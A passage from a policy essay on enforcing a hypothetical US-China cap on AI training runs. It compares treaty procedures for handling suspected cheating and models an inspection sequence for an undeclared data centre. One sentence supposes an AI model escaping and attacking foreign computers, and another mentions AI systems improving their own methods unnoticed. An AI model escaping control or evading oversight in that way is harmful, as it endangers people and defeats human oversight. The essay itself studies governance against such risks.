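| Export controls | Washington eases them in return for verified limits on dangerous AI | Washington keeps them whatever limits China accepts |
| National AI project | The state lets a rival check that the project stays within agreed limits | The state seeks a decisive military lead and refuses any limits |
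| Data centres | Most of the computing serves paying customers | Most of it trains models for the armed forces |
| Secrecy | Developers confidentially show neutral evaluators what their models can do | Developers hide even the existence of their models |
| Calls to slow down | The leader slows first and accepts a smaller lead | The leader asks others to stop while it continues in private |

### When the suspicion is correct

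Some suspicions are correct, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. In Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, Van Jackson worries about feedback loops between China and the United States but also doubts that either country's intentions are purely defensive. A state may also have mixed motives, for instance if it sincerely fears losing control of AI and also wants to be the one that controls it.

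Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, follow the logic of deterrence. They expect China to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and want the United States to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development unless China agrees to a mutual deal. The threat could work if China wants an advantage and believes the threat, but if China mainly fears containment, it would confirm that fear and give China another reason to build its own chips.

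Even a correct judgement about a rival's motives does not show whether it has cheated, because a greedy state may comply when it expects cheating to be detected. Suppose A is 70% sure that B is greedy, and that under strong verification greedy states cheat in 10% of review periods and security seekers in 2%. The chance that B is cheating is 7.6% before any alarm, and an alarm from the indicator with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate raises it to only 43%. If greedy states cheated in half of review periods, the same alarm would raise it to 83%.

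## Procedures between a suspicion and a response

A government that is 43% sure its rival is cheating has reason to do something, but not enough reason to leave an agreement. International law and several arms control agreements have procedures for this situation. The procedures differ in how fast they work, who decides, and whether they protect better against false alarms or missed violations.

### What treaty law allows

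The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) supplies default rules for treaties that lack their own. Article 60 defines a material breach as either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other side to suspend or end the agreement, in whole or in part. Because the test is the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation, lawyers could argue over whether a training run 1% above the limit is a material breach.

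The accusing state must notify the other side and, unless the matter is especially urgent, wait at least three months. If the other side objects, the two must look for a peaceful settlement. The United States never ratified this convention, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

A dispute over dams on the Danube shows how an accuser can act too early. In May 1992, Hungary gave notice that it was ending its treaty with Czechoslovakia on a joint dam project, partly because Czechoslovakia was building a canal to divert the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Czechoslovakia had not broken the treaty by building the canal, but only by diverting the water five months after Hungary's notice. Hungary therefore had no breach to rely on when it gave notice. By the same reasoning, building a data centre big enough for a forbidden training run would not breach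 a ban on such runs until someone started one.

The court also rejected Czechoslovakia's defence that the diversion was a lawful countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal act taken in response to another state's violation. It found that taking control of a shared river was out of proportion to Hungary's earlier abandonment of its share of the work. Rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 require countermeasures to be reversible as far as possible and to end when the violation does. According to the commission's commentary, a state that is wrong about the violation may be liable for its own response, even if it acted in good faith. A would take a risk under these rules if it trained a larger model in response to B's suspected violation, because it could not undo what it learned from the training.

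Many arms control treaties have a simpler exit that lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give notice, three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and six under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) and INF treaties, but it needs no finding of breach. The United States left the ABM Treaty this way without accusing Russia of cheating. It used both routes with the INF Treaty. In December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply, then suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. A departing state can use the notice period to correct a mistake if it wants to.

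### A private committee

The Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972, discussed "ambiguous" situations under their first missile agreements. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept the proceedings private. The commission could not rule on anything, so every solution needed both sides' consent.

A 1978 State Department review describes how this worked. In 1973 the Americans saw new silos that might have been forbidden missile launchers. The Soviets said they were launch-control centres, and later intelligence supported that explanation. When the Americans complained that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar during missile tests, the activity soon stopped. The Soviets in turn complained about shelters over American silos, which blocked the view from satellites. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather,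 but later cut their size by about half. In 1976 the Soviets reported an execution error of their own. They had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers, and they accepted a temporary restriction on new missile submarines until the work was done.

Privacy let each side change its conduct without admitting guilt, but it also let a cheater stall. The commission never resolved the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Moscow took six years to admit that the radar was a violation. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called the commission an "Orwellian memory-hole" for American complaints. The commission worked best when both governments wanted the agreement to survive.

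### Inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much faster procedure, which lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The convention's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and must give it some access inside the site within 108 hours of its arrival. The state may cover equipment and remove sensitive papers, but must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. If the council finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection.

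No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and its target could respond by demanding access to the accuser's own laboratories. A clean result would embarrass the accuser and help a cheater who had moved the evidence in time. The United States also weakened the duty to admit inspectors with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Members have preferred written questions, which the recipient must answer within ten days. In 2021, 45 countries sent Russia questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

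The unused inspections may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. A right to inspect would be of little use for AI if governments considered a request to inspect a grave insult. Routine visits to randomly chosen sites would let A include the suspicious building without making an accusation.

### Reversing the veto

Because Russia or China could veto any Security Council vote to punish Iran, the Iran deal's designers created a procedure called snapback. A participant could notify the council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

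Snapback protects against missed violations because allies of the accused cannot block it. It protects poorly against false alarms, since the complaint needs no independent confirmation and every suspended UN sanction returns at once. The rules also left unclear who counted as a participant. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt. When Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes.

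| Procedure | Speed | Who decides | Against false alarms | Against missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material breach | Usually three months or more | The accuser, but the accused can object | Fair | Weak if the harm comes quickly |
| Countermeasures | Days or weeks | The accuser, at its own legal risk | Fair, if the response is reversible | Fair |
| Supreme-interests withdrawal | Three to six months | The departing state | Weak | Strong, since it needs no proof |
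| Consultative commission | Weeks to years | Both sides together | Strong | Weak against a rival that stalls |
| Challenge inspection | About five days from notice to access | The accuser, unless a large majority objects | Strong on paper | Strong on paper, but untested |
| Snapback | 30 days | One complaining participant, if a permanent member backs it | Weak | Strong |

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

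The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI training, but in 2026 they began setting up a channel to discuss AI risks. On 24 September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a statement by China's commerce ministry that the first dialogue took place within that month's trade talks. President Xi's visit to Washington ended the next day, and each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

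*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". The different terms may reflect only President Trump's dislike of the term AI. But if SI came to mean only the most advanced systems, the channel would cover an accident with a weaker model under the Chinese text but not under the White House's.

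EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover testing models before release, which China's public summary did not mention.

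The November round probably did not take place as a separate meeting. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", but it mentions neither a dialogue round nor the channel.

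The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account includes only Xi's more general remark that AI should stay under human control. There seems to be no public record of an agreed definition of an incident or of a working channel. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

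A working channel would let B warn A that one of B's models had escaped and was attacking foreign computers, which could stop A from mistaking the attack for an act of war. But the channel would not be a compliance body. If A saw an unexplained building, A would have to start the exchange by asking B about it, and the building could not break a promise because neither government has promised to limit training. The United States and the Soviet Union handled warnings and compliance separately. They opened a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, but still needed the commission of 1972 to discuss compliance.

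### Proposals for the missing parts

Wagman's list of shared warning signs, such as unusual increases in chip use, could fill part of the gap. If both governments agreed on the list beforehand, B would know which changes would prompt a question and could explain them early. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals little.

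A trade response could come in steps. Salib and Goldstein want the threat of throttling to bring China into a deal, and the same threat could help enforce one. A can easily restore a suspended licence or tariff cut. If no agreement obliges A to sell a product, A can also stop selling it without proving a breach. Chips may be a poor choice, however. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200s available to them under licence, so a threat to withhold them would put little pressure on China. The two countries have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, and A could suspend those cuts a little at a time.

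A neutral panel could judge the technical evidence. The Iran deal provided for a three-member advisory board, with one member from each side of the dispute and a third who was independent. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion. An independent member would be harder to find for an AI agreement, because many of the people who understand large training runs work for American or Chinese companies.

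### A sequence for the unexplained data centre

Suppose A and B have agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the power draw of B's undeclared 10-megawatt building has raised the probability that B is cheating to 32%. The table's probabilities rest on invented assumptions. A compliant B gives a convincing answer 80% of the time, and a cheating B does so 30% of the time. If the answer is unconvincing, A asks for an inspection, which a compliant B refuses 20% of the time and a cheating B 80%. Inspectors find evidence of cheating at 80% of the sites where it occurred and wrongly report it at 2% of the others.

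| Day | Step | What happens | Probability that B is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Query | A privately shows B its readings and asks what the building is for | 32% |
| 7 | Deadline | B's answer is convincing | 15% |
| | | B's answer is not convincing | 62% |
| 14 | Inspection | Inspectors find nothing | 8% |
| | | B refuses entry | 87% |
| | | Inspectors find evidence of a violation | 94% |
| 15 | Partial response | If B refused entry or inspectors found evidence, A suspends some tariff cuts | |
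| 35 | Review | A neutral panel reports on the evidence and on any access B has since allowed | |
| 45 | Restoration | The tariff cuts return unless the panel confirms a breach or B still refuses entry | |

If the response rule requires A to be more than 50% sure before suspending and more than 90% sure before withdrawing, B's refusal justifies only the suspension. The last step reverses the logic of snapback, because the penalty ends unless A persuades the panel to keep it. If the alarm was false, A should also tell B so and record the harmless explanation for the building for future reviews.

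Under these assumptions, only about 4% of compliant rivals that set off the alarm would face a penalty. But a third of cheats would escape, nearly all because they had a good cover story. A could catch some of these by also inspecting a random share of the sites with convincing explanations, though it would then intrude on more sites that had done nothing wrong.

### Whether AI would outrun the process

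One objection is that a cheater could finish a training run before the diplomats finish their work. A's first response comes on day 15. By then, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would have done about 5% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but 100,000 would have done half. After a year of sixfold efficiency growth, 100,000 chips could reach the same capability in five days. B may also have started long before A noticed the building.

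The deadlines could be shorter for larger sites, with hours instead of a week to answer questions about a building with 100,000 chips. The chemical weapons rules show that governments will accept such deadlines on paper. Inspectors who already live in the country could meet them more easily than a team that has to fly in. The Soviet missile commission's twice-yearly sessions would be far too slow.

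B could also agree to switch off the connections between the building's chips during the inquiry. If the chips rented for $2 an hour, idling 10,000 of them for two weeks would cost about $7 million. A could refund B if the alarm proved false, which would give A a reason not to raise alarms carelessly. A freeze would be most useful at the largest sites, where even a short delay matters. B could not safely freeze a building that ran a hospital's computers.

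Neither remedy would help much if the dangerous advance came from AI systems improving their own methods in many small experiments. Such work might never involve a training run large enough to notice, and the inquiry would then start too late, however quickly it was carried out. A could hedge by preparing to resume its own training while it waited for B's answer. But B might read those preparations as a violation, so the agreement would have to specify in advance which preparations were allowed.
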